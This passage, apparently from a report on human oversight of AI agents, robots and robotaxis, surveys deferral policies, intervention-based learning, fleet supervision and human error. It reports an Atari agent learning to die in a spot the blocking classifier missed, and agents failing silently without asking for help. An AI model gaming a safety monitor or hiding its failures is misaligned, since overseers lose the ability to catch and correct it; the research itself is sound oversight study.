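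Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study cases that can wait in a queue of up to eight. In their main tests, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. If they could review every case immediately, the program should hand over any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The queue lowers that threshold:

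| Cases already waiting | Hand over if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

These thresholds follow from the paper's formulas for the last case of the day. Earlier in the day they are the same or lower, because each case handed over can also delay later ones. With seven cases waiting, the program should give an answer that is probably wrong, because a review would carry a larger penalty than the error. This is reasonable for a quiz question but not for a medical diagnosis, where errors would need a much larger penalty.

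The program also has to find out how accurate it is. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. On a set of medical exam questions, when all 20 answers matched, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one only 68%. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones. A program that treated the share of matching answers as its accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from experts' reviews.

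A program that learns from reviews can check an answer only by handing the case to an expert. If the first few reviews happen to go well, it may stop asking for them, and its overconfidence would then go undetected. The researchers' method therefore assumes that an answer is unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise, which adds to the experts' workload at the start.

### When the person is wrong

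Both the pairwise policy and the queueing model assume that people always answer correctly. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. Alone, the program was right 92.7% of the time. When it handed cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, but treated that reviewer as perfect, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time improves accuracy on cases the program gets right 60% of the time, but lowers it on cases the program gets right 95% of the time.

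People's accuracy can also change during the day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, compared with a typical 50. They trained a program to consider how many cases a person has already handled when deciding whether to hand over the next one. In one of their assumed patterns, a person's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% early in the session and later falls towards 70%. A program that is right 85% of the time should hand a case to this person early on, but handle it itself once the person is tired. The researchers tested this only with simulated people.

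### Agents that don't notice the problem

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could get the missing information by asking a simulated person the right questions. Four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

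Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the instructions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for simulated science tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 tasks that it had completed with full instructions, and it asked no questions in 59 of them.

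Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the best model in December 2026 solved about 80% of the tasks, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the original paper, since Opus 4.6 solved only 24% there. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions that covered more of the gaps, and it solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

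An agent that fails without asking for help takes up none of its supervisors' time and looks like one that is doing well. Improving the order in which supervisors answer questions can't help an agent that never asks one. To find these failures, an operator needs checks that don't depend on the agent, such as reviewing a random sample of finished work, but these checks also take up supervisors' time.

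### Mistakes that can't be undone

The models above minimise average loss, which makes little sense when a single error can cause an irreversible catastrophe. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. This is because the danger may lie in the situations the agent didn't ask about.

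Under two further conditions, though, the share of steps at which the agent asks for help can fall towards zero while its total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. An action the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one, and the mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that an agent could learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to settings where an agent's actions permanently change what it can do later.

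The condition about similar situations is hard for machines on the road to meet. Just before its rounding fault, the Pony.ai test car was in almost the same situation as on many uneventful trips. The proofs also assume that the mentor answers at once. An agent asks most when it is new, which is also when its guesses are most likely to be wrong. If a company launched many agents together, their questions would peak at the same time and some agents would have to wait. Waiting is safe for a purchasing agent but may not be possible for a car in moving traffic.

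## Can today's supervision reduce the need for tomorrow's?

Agents tend to need the most help when they are new. So far we have treated an intervention as preventing a single failure, but a recording of what the supervisor did can also become training data. If the whole fleet learns from these corrections, a company could start with many supervisors and need fewer later.

### Learning from corrections

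Many robots first learn by imitation. People control the robot during a task, and a program learns to reproduce their actions. When the robot acts on its own, small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. More demonstrations do not help much, because skilled people rarely get into those situations.

Learning from interventions fills this gap in four steps:

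1. The robot attempts the task with its current program.
2. A supervisor takes over when the attempt goes wrong.
3. The situations and the supervisor's actions join the training data.
4. Engineers retrain the program on the larger dataset, and the robot tries again.

The basic method is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), two rounds of it raised a robot's average progress on folding a box and hanging a jacket from 7% to 51% and then to 80%. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next corrections could address mistakes in later steps.

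*SOP* (2026) compares corrections with extra demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised one robot program's success rate from 58% to 61%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57% to 80%.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to hand the supervisor's job to a program. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such an agent normally has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid one.

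Two of the researchers watched agents play Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. Whenever an agent chose a catastrophic action, the researchers replaced it with a safe one before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, they trained a classifier to imitate their decisions. The classifier permanently took over the blocking, and the agents played on at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

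| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

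Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier didn't detect the danger there, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised level. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

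Even in Pong, where a few hours of human work let a classifier replace the human supervisor, the classifier had to keep running. Agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them never stopped causing catastrophes, because they kept forgetting what they had learned about them. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

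The test was also fairly easy, because a last-moment action could prevent each catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues expect the method to be less useful when the critical mistake comes long before the harm, as it sometimes does in driving.

### Setting a budget for interventions

The game supervisors watched every frame. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) instead let software call the supervisor when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, within a budget the operator sets. The software measures unfamiliarity by comparing several versions of the robot's program, each trained on a different sample of the data. If they output very different movements, the situation is probably new. A separate program estimates the risk that the robot will fail to complete the task.

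With a budget of 1%, the software sets each threshold so that 1% of the moments the robot has experienced would exceed it. Out of 10,000 moments, 100 would count as unfamiliar and 100 as risky. Either is enough to trigger a call, so the total can approach 2%. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, the actual rates were 1.15% and 0.79%.

Robots that learned this way completed 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for robots trained by a person who watched continuously and decided when to step in. However, the budget limits how often the software calls the supervisor, not how long each intervention lasts. In successful training attempts, the supervisor made 42% of the movements under ThriftyDAgger, but only 17% when the supervisor decided when to step in. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra human work. That probably isn't the only cause, because a version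 that ignored unfamiliarity also relied heavily on the supervisor (33% of movements) and succeeded only 49 times.

Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, even though their supervisors played a card game between requests for help. When people had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to help, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks, even though the supervisors had no card game to play.

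### Many robots and a few supervisors

A correction is worth more in a fleet, because every robot can learn from it. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies fleets in which a small team of supervisors helps robots that all run the same program. A priority function scores each robot, and free supervisors go to the robots with the highest scores, much as under the Whittle index rule, but the scores change as the robots learn. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

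The researchers measure success by the return on human effort:

return = (supervisors ÷ robots) × tasks completed ÷ (1 + supervisor time used)

Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 600 tasks using 99 units of supervisor time. The return is 0.1 × 600 ÷ 100, or 0.6. If they complete another 600 tasks using only 50 more units, the return rises to 0.8. The return measures productivity, so it counts a fall or a crash only as lost work. Hoque and colleagues note that a fleet whose failures are dangerous might instead aim to minimise those failures.

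The researchers' own priority rule, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty and risk), normally prioritizes robots that have already fallen or dropped something, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those likely to fail soon. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, it achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the rules it was compared with. The supervisors were programs already expert at the tasks.

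To see what the robots had learned, the researchers then let them work for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets after a failure. The table gives successes, with resets in brackets.

| Training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra demonstrations, no corrections | 0 (11,925) | 33 (1,134) | 70 (523) |
| Help for random robots | 746 (340) | 207 (232) | 7,360 (2,954) |
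| Help for the most uncertain robots first | 618 (570) | 257 (109) | 3,032 (1,765) |
| C.U.R. | 771 (289) | 257 (64) | 6,033 (2,344) |
| Expert program in full control | 894 (115) | 293 (1) | 21,609 (1,202) |

The robots learned far more from corrections than from extra demonstrations that took about as much supervisor time. The evidence for carefully choosing which robots to help is weaker. When supervisors helped robots at random, the robots learned two-legged walking almost as well as they did with C.U.R., and they learned cube-turning better. C.U.R.'s clearest advantage was fewer falls in the walking tasks.

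Adding supervisors also had diminishing returns. Teams of 25 and 50 achieved very similar results in the walking tasks, and a team of 10 had the highest return on effort. A lone supervisor spent all their time resetting robots, which failed faster than one person could reset them.

In a physical test, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms pushing blocks. C.U.R. performed best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a program that imitates them looks uncertain even when any of them would work.

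### The robot in most danger may teach the least

Standing a fallen robot back up returns it to work but gives the program nothing to imitate. C.U.R. therefore ignores fallen robots for the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps in the two-legged task and the first 2,500 in the cube task, leaving them idle while supervisors drive some of the others. Versions without this initial phase completed fewer tasks and had a lower return on effort.

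When robots learn from corrections, the value of attending to one has a second part:

benefit = harm prevented now + later harm that the lesson prevents across the fleet

Suppose robot A is about to lose 10 because of a freak event that will never recur. Robot B is about to lose 2, but the fleet will meet B's problem 1,000 more times, and helping B now would make failure one percentage point less likely each time. The future benefit is 1,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20, so helping B is worth 22 in total, compared with 10 for helping A.

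This is reasonable if the loss is idle time. But if A is carrying a passenger who could be hurt, the passenger would bear the risk for a lesson that benefits others. A company can partly avoid this conflict by teaching in quiet periods. The pool of 21 supervisors that misses fewer than 0.1% of calls is busy only 48% of the time, so its members could use the remaining time to correct robots in no danger. They would need to stop at once when an urgent call arrived.

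How much a correction teaches also depends on its timing. A correction made after a robot drops an object shows it how to pick the object up again, not how to avoid dropping it. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), robots that learned from late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful attempts, while those that learned from early corrections made 21 in the same number of attempts. Triggering supervision only when a failure is almost certain saves human attention, but it may teach robots to make unnecessary movements.

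*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests a remedy for late corrections. After rescuing the robot, the supervisor puts the objects back where they started and demonstrates the whole task. When a robot was learning to put a pen in a holder, its success rate after the first round was 38% with this method and 14% without it, but the difference had disappeared by the second round.

Some human corrections are no better than the robot's own action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when a robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

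### Robots that learn at work

Several groups have recently shown that real robots can improve quickly this way. In *SOP*, ten two-armed robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes while people corrected them. A central computer retrained their shared program, and the robots adopted the updates between tasks. After three hours, they succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks for 16 robots that learned from both corrections and their own attempts.

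The intervention rate, usually the share of time or steps under human control, often falls as well. *ARMADA* (2025) reports a drop of 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an older system. ARMADA's rate started higher, partly because its method of rewinding failed attempts requires more human help, so it had more room to fall. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rate fell during training as robots reached 100% success on nearly all tasks within one to two and a half hours.

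A supervisor who rarely intervenes may still have to watch the whole time. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retrained a robot while it practised inserting screwdriver bits. Over 21.6 minutes of robot activity, the supervisor was in control for 48 seconds, or 3.7% of the time. The supervisor also had to watch the other 21 minutes to decide when to take over, so one person couldn't necessarily supervise 27 such robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), learning systems of this kind generally still rely on a person to monitor the robot and choose when to intervene.

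The largest experiment, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), came closer to eliminating corrections. People first trained the robots with demonstrations and corrections, and then the robots learned only from their own attempts. Software compared the last few seconds before each failure with successful attempts by any robot, and gave similar moments in those attempts more weight in training. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

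People still had to set up each attempt and judge whether it succeeded, so that work grows with the fleet. The 98.3% success rate reflects two failures in 120 test attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.2% and 6%. A rate in that range may be good enough for packaging, but a car that failed at even 0.2% of its merges would be far too dangerous.

### Why later hours teach less

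As an agent improves, its supervisor sees fewer failures to correct. Suppose each attempt takes a minute, a person watches continuously, and 100 corrections make failures ten times rarer.

| Failure rate | Corrections per hour of watching | Hours needed for 100 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 1,667 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 16,667 |

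The last row amounts to about eight years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues make a similar calculation for their games:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

A safer agent can make it harder to train its automatic supervisor, because it produces fewer examples of attempted catastrophes. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that safe from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents explore very slowly, the researchers estimate that collecting enough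 examples would take at least a year.

On-call supervision spares people most of the watching, but it relies on a trigger to detect failures. Suppose the trigger catches every failure and gives a false alarm in 1% of attempts. When the agent fails once in 10 attempts, 91% of calls involve a real failure. When it fails once in 1,000, only 9% do. The agent also never learns from failures that the trigger misses.

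Larger fleets encounter rare failures sooner. In *SOP*, one robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking shelves, while four robots took 72 minutes. *SOP* describes this as roughly linear scaling, but the four robots ran for a combined 287 minutes, so they learned less from each minute of robot time.

Supervisors can also look for failures where they are most likely. One robot program that Ankile and colleagues studied succeeded 86% of the time, and a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95% of its failures. If all positions are equally common, the program fails about half the time in the hard quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. Supervising only the hard positions would therefore produce nearly four times as many corrections per attempt as choosing positions at random.

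In each round, Ankile and colleagues start some attempts from positions where the robot has just failed and the rest from positions far from any it has tried. Combined with software that learns from failures to pick better actions, this raised final success rates on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over ordinary corrections, with the same number of supervised attempts. The method depends on a person being able to recreate difficult situations safely, which is possible for a pen in an awkward position but not for a near-collision on a motorway.

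### Why fewer interventions may not mean more safety

The intervention rate depends on the method of deciding when a person should help, as well as on the agent. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports rates of 5%, 6% and 26% for three such methods on the same block-insertion task. With a fixed intervention budget, as in ThriftyDAgger, the operator largely sets the rate in advance.

It can even fall while the danger grows. This invented example compares a fleet before and after retraining:

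| Per 1,000 tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 20 | 10 |
| Dangerous situations that the trigger catches | 18 | 4 |
| False alarms | 32 | 6 |
| Total interventions | 50 | 10 |
| Dangerous situations without a supervisor | 2 | 6 |

Interventions fall by 80%, but three times as many dangerous situations go unsupervised. This could happen if retraining mostly eliminates the failures that the trigger detects and introduces a few that it doesn't.

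Gu and colleagues say that their intervention rate doesn't measure how well the robot works alone, which they test separately. Their training record includes only successful attempts, so its intervention rate leaves out the failures. Ankile and colleagues' results show how misleading the rate can be. While robots learned to place a nut on a peg, people controlled them for a similar share of the time under the new method and the ordinary one. Yet in the final tests without help, the robots trained with the new method succeeded 10 percentage points more often.

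A robot's good record may also stop predicting its performance after an update. In *F4R* (2026), retraining a robot on its failures lowered its success at putting a cup on a coaster from 60% to 50%, before a second round raised it to 90%. If a fleet shared one program, such a drop would affect every robot at once, and a company that had cut supervisors because of the earlier record would face a surge of calls for help.

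A better test is to let the agent work without help in situations it hasn't trained on. Ankile and colleagues conducted 2,550 such trials without telling the person running each one which version of the program was in use. Where failures could injure someone, a company could instead keep the trigger that calls for human help unchanged between versions and have people review a random sample of the periods when it didn't call anyone. If reviewers found no missed danger in 3,000 such periods, the company could be 95% confident that the trigger missed danger in fewer than one in 1,000. An intervention rate can't provide that assurance, and robotaxi companies seldom disclose theirs.

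## How well do people supervise when they are called in now and then?

Apart from a few simulations with imperfect reviewers, the models so far assume that people respond correctly when called in. Experiments since the 1940s have shown several ways people make mistakes. A few trials have also tested whether software that directs people's attention improves the results.

### Why more staff can't make up for mistakes

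Coverage measures only whether a supervisor is free to answer. For the dangers that the trigger catches,

protection = coverage × share of accidents that a called supervisor prevents

If coverage is 99.9% and supervisors prevent 80% of the accidents they are called to, protection is 79.9%. Raising coverage to 99.9999% increases protection only to 80%.

The table applies this to the earlier pool with an offered load of 10, where calls can't wait. The prevention rates of 80% and 95% are invented.

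| Supervisors on duty | Coverage | Accidents left out of 1,000 if supervisors prevent 80% | Accidents left if they prevent 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91.6% | 267 | 130 |
| 21 | 99.91% | 201 | 51 |
| 29 | 99.9999% | 200 | 50 |

Adding eight people to a team of 21 supervisors prevents one more accident in 1,000, while raising the original team's performance from 80% to 95% prevents 150 more. Thirteen good supervisors prevent more accidents than 29 mediocre ones. More staff can help indirectly if people are overworked, but the team of 21 is already idle about half the time. Supervisors do make mistakes in practice. For example, a remote helper gave a robotaxi wrong guidance about a school bus.

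### Losing alertness

The classic experiment on keeping watch for long periods is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three.

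This counts against continuous supervision. A person watching one reliable car has even less to react to than Mackworth's volunteers did, and must watch for a whole shift instead of two hours. On-call supervision largely avoids the problem because software monitors the car, although a supervisor who has waited a long time for a call may not be fully alert when it comes.

### Relying on automation that is usually right

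In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

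People can rely too much on automation whether they supervise it continuously or only when called. Someone who watches a self-driving car continuously may stop checking it, and an on-call supervisor may stop questioning the car's report of the problem. People who approve a software agent's requests all day can also start approving them without checking.

Experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast images, with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced. The radiologists had a clear question to answer, much like a supervisor who has just been called in.

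### Missing rare dangers

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One reason was that people who rarely found anything gave up sooner on each picture.

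This counts against continuous supervision, since a good agent may run for months between serious failures. Whether it also counts against on-call supervision depends on the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of a cautious merging trigger, only one supervised merge in 50,000 would have ended in a crash without help. If a team of 21 receives 1,200 calls an hour, each supervisor handles about 57 an hour and would meet a real danger once in about 109 eight-hour shifts, or roughly twice a year.

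The comparison with searching pictures is inexact, because a remote driver handles the whole merge whether or not it is dangerous, and so practises the manoeuvre on every call, even if they seldom practise avoiding a crash. The problem is more serious for a supervisor who must first decide whether to intervene.

### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

Someone who answers a call has to work out where the other cars are, which an attentive person in the driving seat already knows. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the traffic. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to place the cars correctly, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' speeds relative to their own. In other experiments, drivers took about 8 seconds to notice developing hazards and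 about 12 to feel safe enough to take control in a simulator.

This problem is mainly a drawback of on-call supervision, though it also affects a continuous watcher whose mind has wandered. It matters especially for merging, which depends on relative speeds. But a merging driver only has to find one suitable gap, not reconstruct three lanes of traffic, and a display could show the other cars' speeds.

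Distance makes supervision harder. In a doctoral thesis on remote operators, Mutzenich (2022) expects that they will inevitably be less aware of the situation than someone in the vehicle. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, British guidelines nevertheless require a remote operator to match a safety driver's awareness and response time.

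### Are five to eight seconds enough?

Research on takeovers appears to support the 5 to 8 seconds that Hickert and colleagues allow. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 papers on drivers who take over from an automated car. They quote an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The 2.72-second average comes from the same 520 averages that the MIT researchers cited to justify 5 seconds in their later simulation.

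However, by this definition a takeover ends at the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The driver may still not understand the traffic or have the car under control. A minority of drivers also take much longer than average, so planning for the average leaves them too little time.

A better comparison is the time budget, which runs from the request until the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, drivers in these studies took 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is slightly above the top of the range for merging. Researchers often use 7 seconds, but one study found that drivers given that long still understood the situation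 poorly, and another concluded that it may be too short for most drivers in real conditions.

The best warning time depends on the goal. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. Another study found that awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

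Cars sometimes give less warning than the shortest of these. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations beyond their limits. When the cars were drifting out of their lane, they alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before crossing the line.

The evidence suggests that 5 to 8 seconds to take control is reasonable for many drivers who are already in the car and face a simple task, but optimistic for a remote supervisor who has to understand a new scene and judge a gap. The merging model allows 15 to 60 seconds for the whole call, including time to understand the situation, but the supervisor must be in control within the first few seconds.

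A longer horizon would help, but it would require many more supervisors. If it doubled from 6 seconds to 12, the stretch of highway that counts as within reach would grow from 168 metres to 372. In traffic where a 6-second horizon leads to calls for 40% of merges, a 12-second one would lead to calls for about 68%. If each call also lasted 36 seconds instead of 30, the offered load would rise from 10 to about 20. Keeping coverage at 99.9% would then take 35 supervisors instead of 21.

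### Software that suggests whom to help

*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) tested whether software can help people divide their attention among robots. More than 150 people each supervised ten robots. The software estimated how much each possible action would improve the team's results, given the time a person would need for it, and suggested the best one in text and by voice. People could ignore the advice or turn the software off, but nobody turned it off.

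In one task, robots searched for green objects while a supervisor freed stuck robots and checked what the robots had found. Forty-four people did the task twice, a week apart, once with advice and once without.

| Setting | Objects hidden | Found without advice | Found with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | 40 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Simulated factory yard | 40 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
| Real robots in an office | 20 | 7.0 | 14.1 |

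All but four people found more objects with the advice, which they followed more than 95% of the time. In a trial with real robots, people found twice as many objects with the advice, but only 12 people took part. Some of them said they were afraid of damaging the robots, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the advice helped more because of this stress. If so, simulations may underestimate its value.

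The other task was a simulated warehouse, where robots brought shelves to a person who packed orders and dealt with obstacles. With 26 orders arriving over twelve and a half minutes, people packed 22 on average without advice and 24 with it. In another group, people packed 23.8 orders when the software considered only the next action in giving advice and 25 when it considered the next two.

Yet the computer science students accepted 92% of the simpler advice and only 81% of the better advice. The researchers suspect that the students couldn't always see the reason for a suggestion whose benefit came later. Students from other subjects, who did a different version of the task, followed more than 98% of the advice whether the software looked two or three steps ahead.

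People's willingness to follow advice can also do harm. To measure how long each action took, the researchers first gave 30 people simple advice that listed jobs in the order they came up, and paid them for following it. These people packed fewer than 8 orders on average, compared with 22 for people without advice. The comparison isn't fair, because the payment rewarded obedience and the unadvised group had already practised once. But it suggests that a poor ranking can be worse than none when people have a reason to obey it.

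Crandall and colleagues found no improvement when people had to follow a timetable the researchers had calculated for a similar search task. Rosenfeld's software updated its advice as the situation changed and left the final choice to the person, which may explain the better result. Both studies measured how much work a team completed. A robot that needed help could wait, and the researchers didn't test whether advice prevents accidents.

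### One reader or two

The largest trial of this kind of allocation comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, but breast radiologists are scarce. The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI helped decide how much human attention each mammogram received.

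The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round.

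| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, so they found more than twice as many cancers per reading. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

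The interval cancers are the best check on whether less reading led to more missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, because the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal. This shows that the new procedure isn't much worse by this measure, but doesn't prove that the procedure is better.

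The trial can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. Removing the second reader from most examinations shouldn't by itself reveal more cancers, so the marks probably account for much of the improvement. The score may also have helped because cancer was less rare in the examinations it assigned to two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the software version used in the trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers detected by screening. At most 16% of the women in the AI group had more than one reading. If the same 87% applied in the trial, cancer was at least five times as common in those women's examinations as in the whole group.

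However, the software gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so under the trial's rule more than half would have had only one reader. A risk score is least useful for dangers that both people and software find hard to detect.

### How far image reading resembles driving

Screening and fleet supervision both have too few experts, face rare but serious dangers, and use software to estimate where people are most needed. The MASAI trial is strong evidence that such software can direct experts' attention well in ordinary work.

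But the trial reveals little about takeover time or surges, because the radiologist can look at a mammogram for as long as necessary, compare it with older images and ask a colleague. The image doesn't change meanwhile, and starting the reading ten minutes late doesn't harm the patient.

The AI in the trial also assigned each examination either one human reader or two, whereas a system with on-call supervision has to decide whether a case gets one supervisor or none. A trial in which nobody read the low-scoring mammograms would be a closer test.

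The results apply best to tasks that can wait, such as reviewing a software agent's finished work or answering a robotaxi that has stopped safely. Colonoscopy is closer to driving in pace, because the software flags possible findings during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI assistance for doctors, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the perceptual tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit. But the doctor performing a colonoscopy is in control throughout and doesn't have to take over from a machine.

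### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about whether a remote person should make split-second decisions at all. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed how people can oversee AI. A working group on driving imagined one person who is responsible for a fleet of cars but does not watch it continuously. The cars would refer critical situations to that person but make time-critical decisions themselves. The person might change a route, send out a team or order a car into a safe state.

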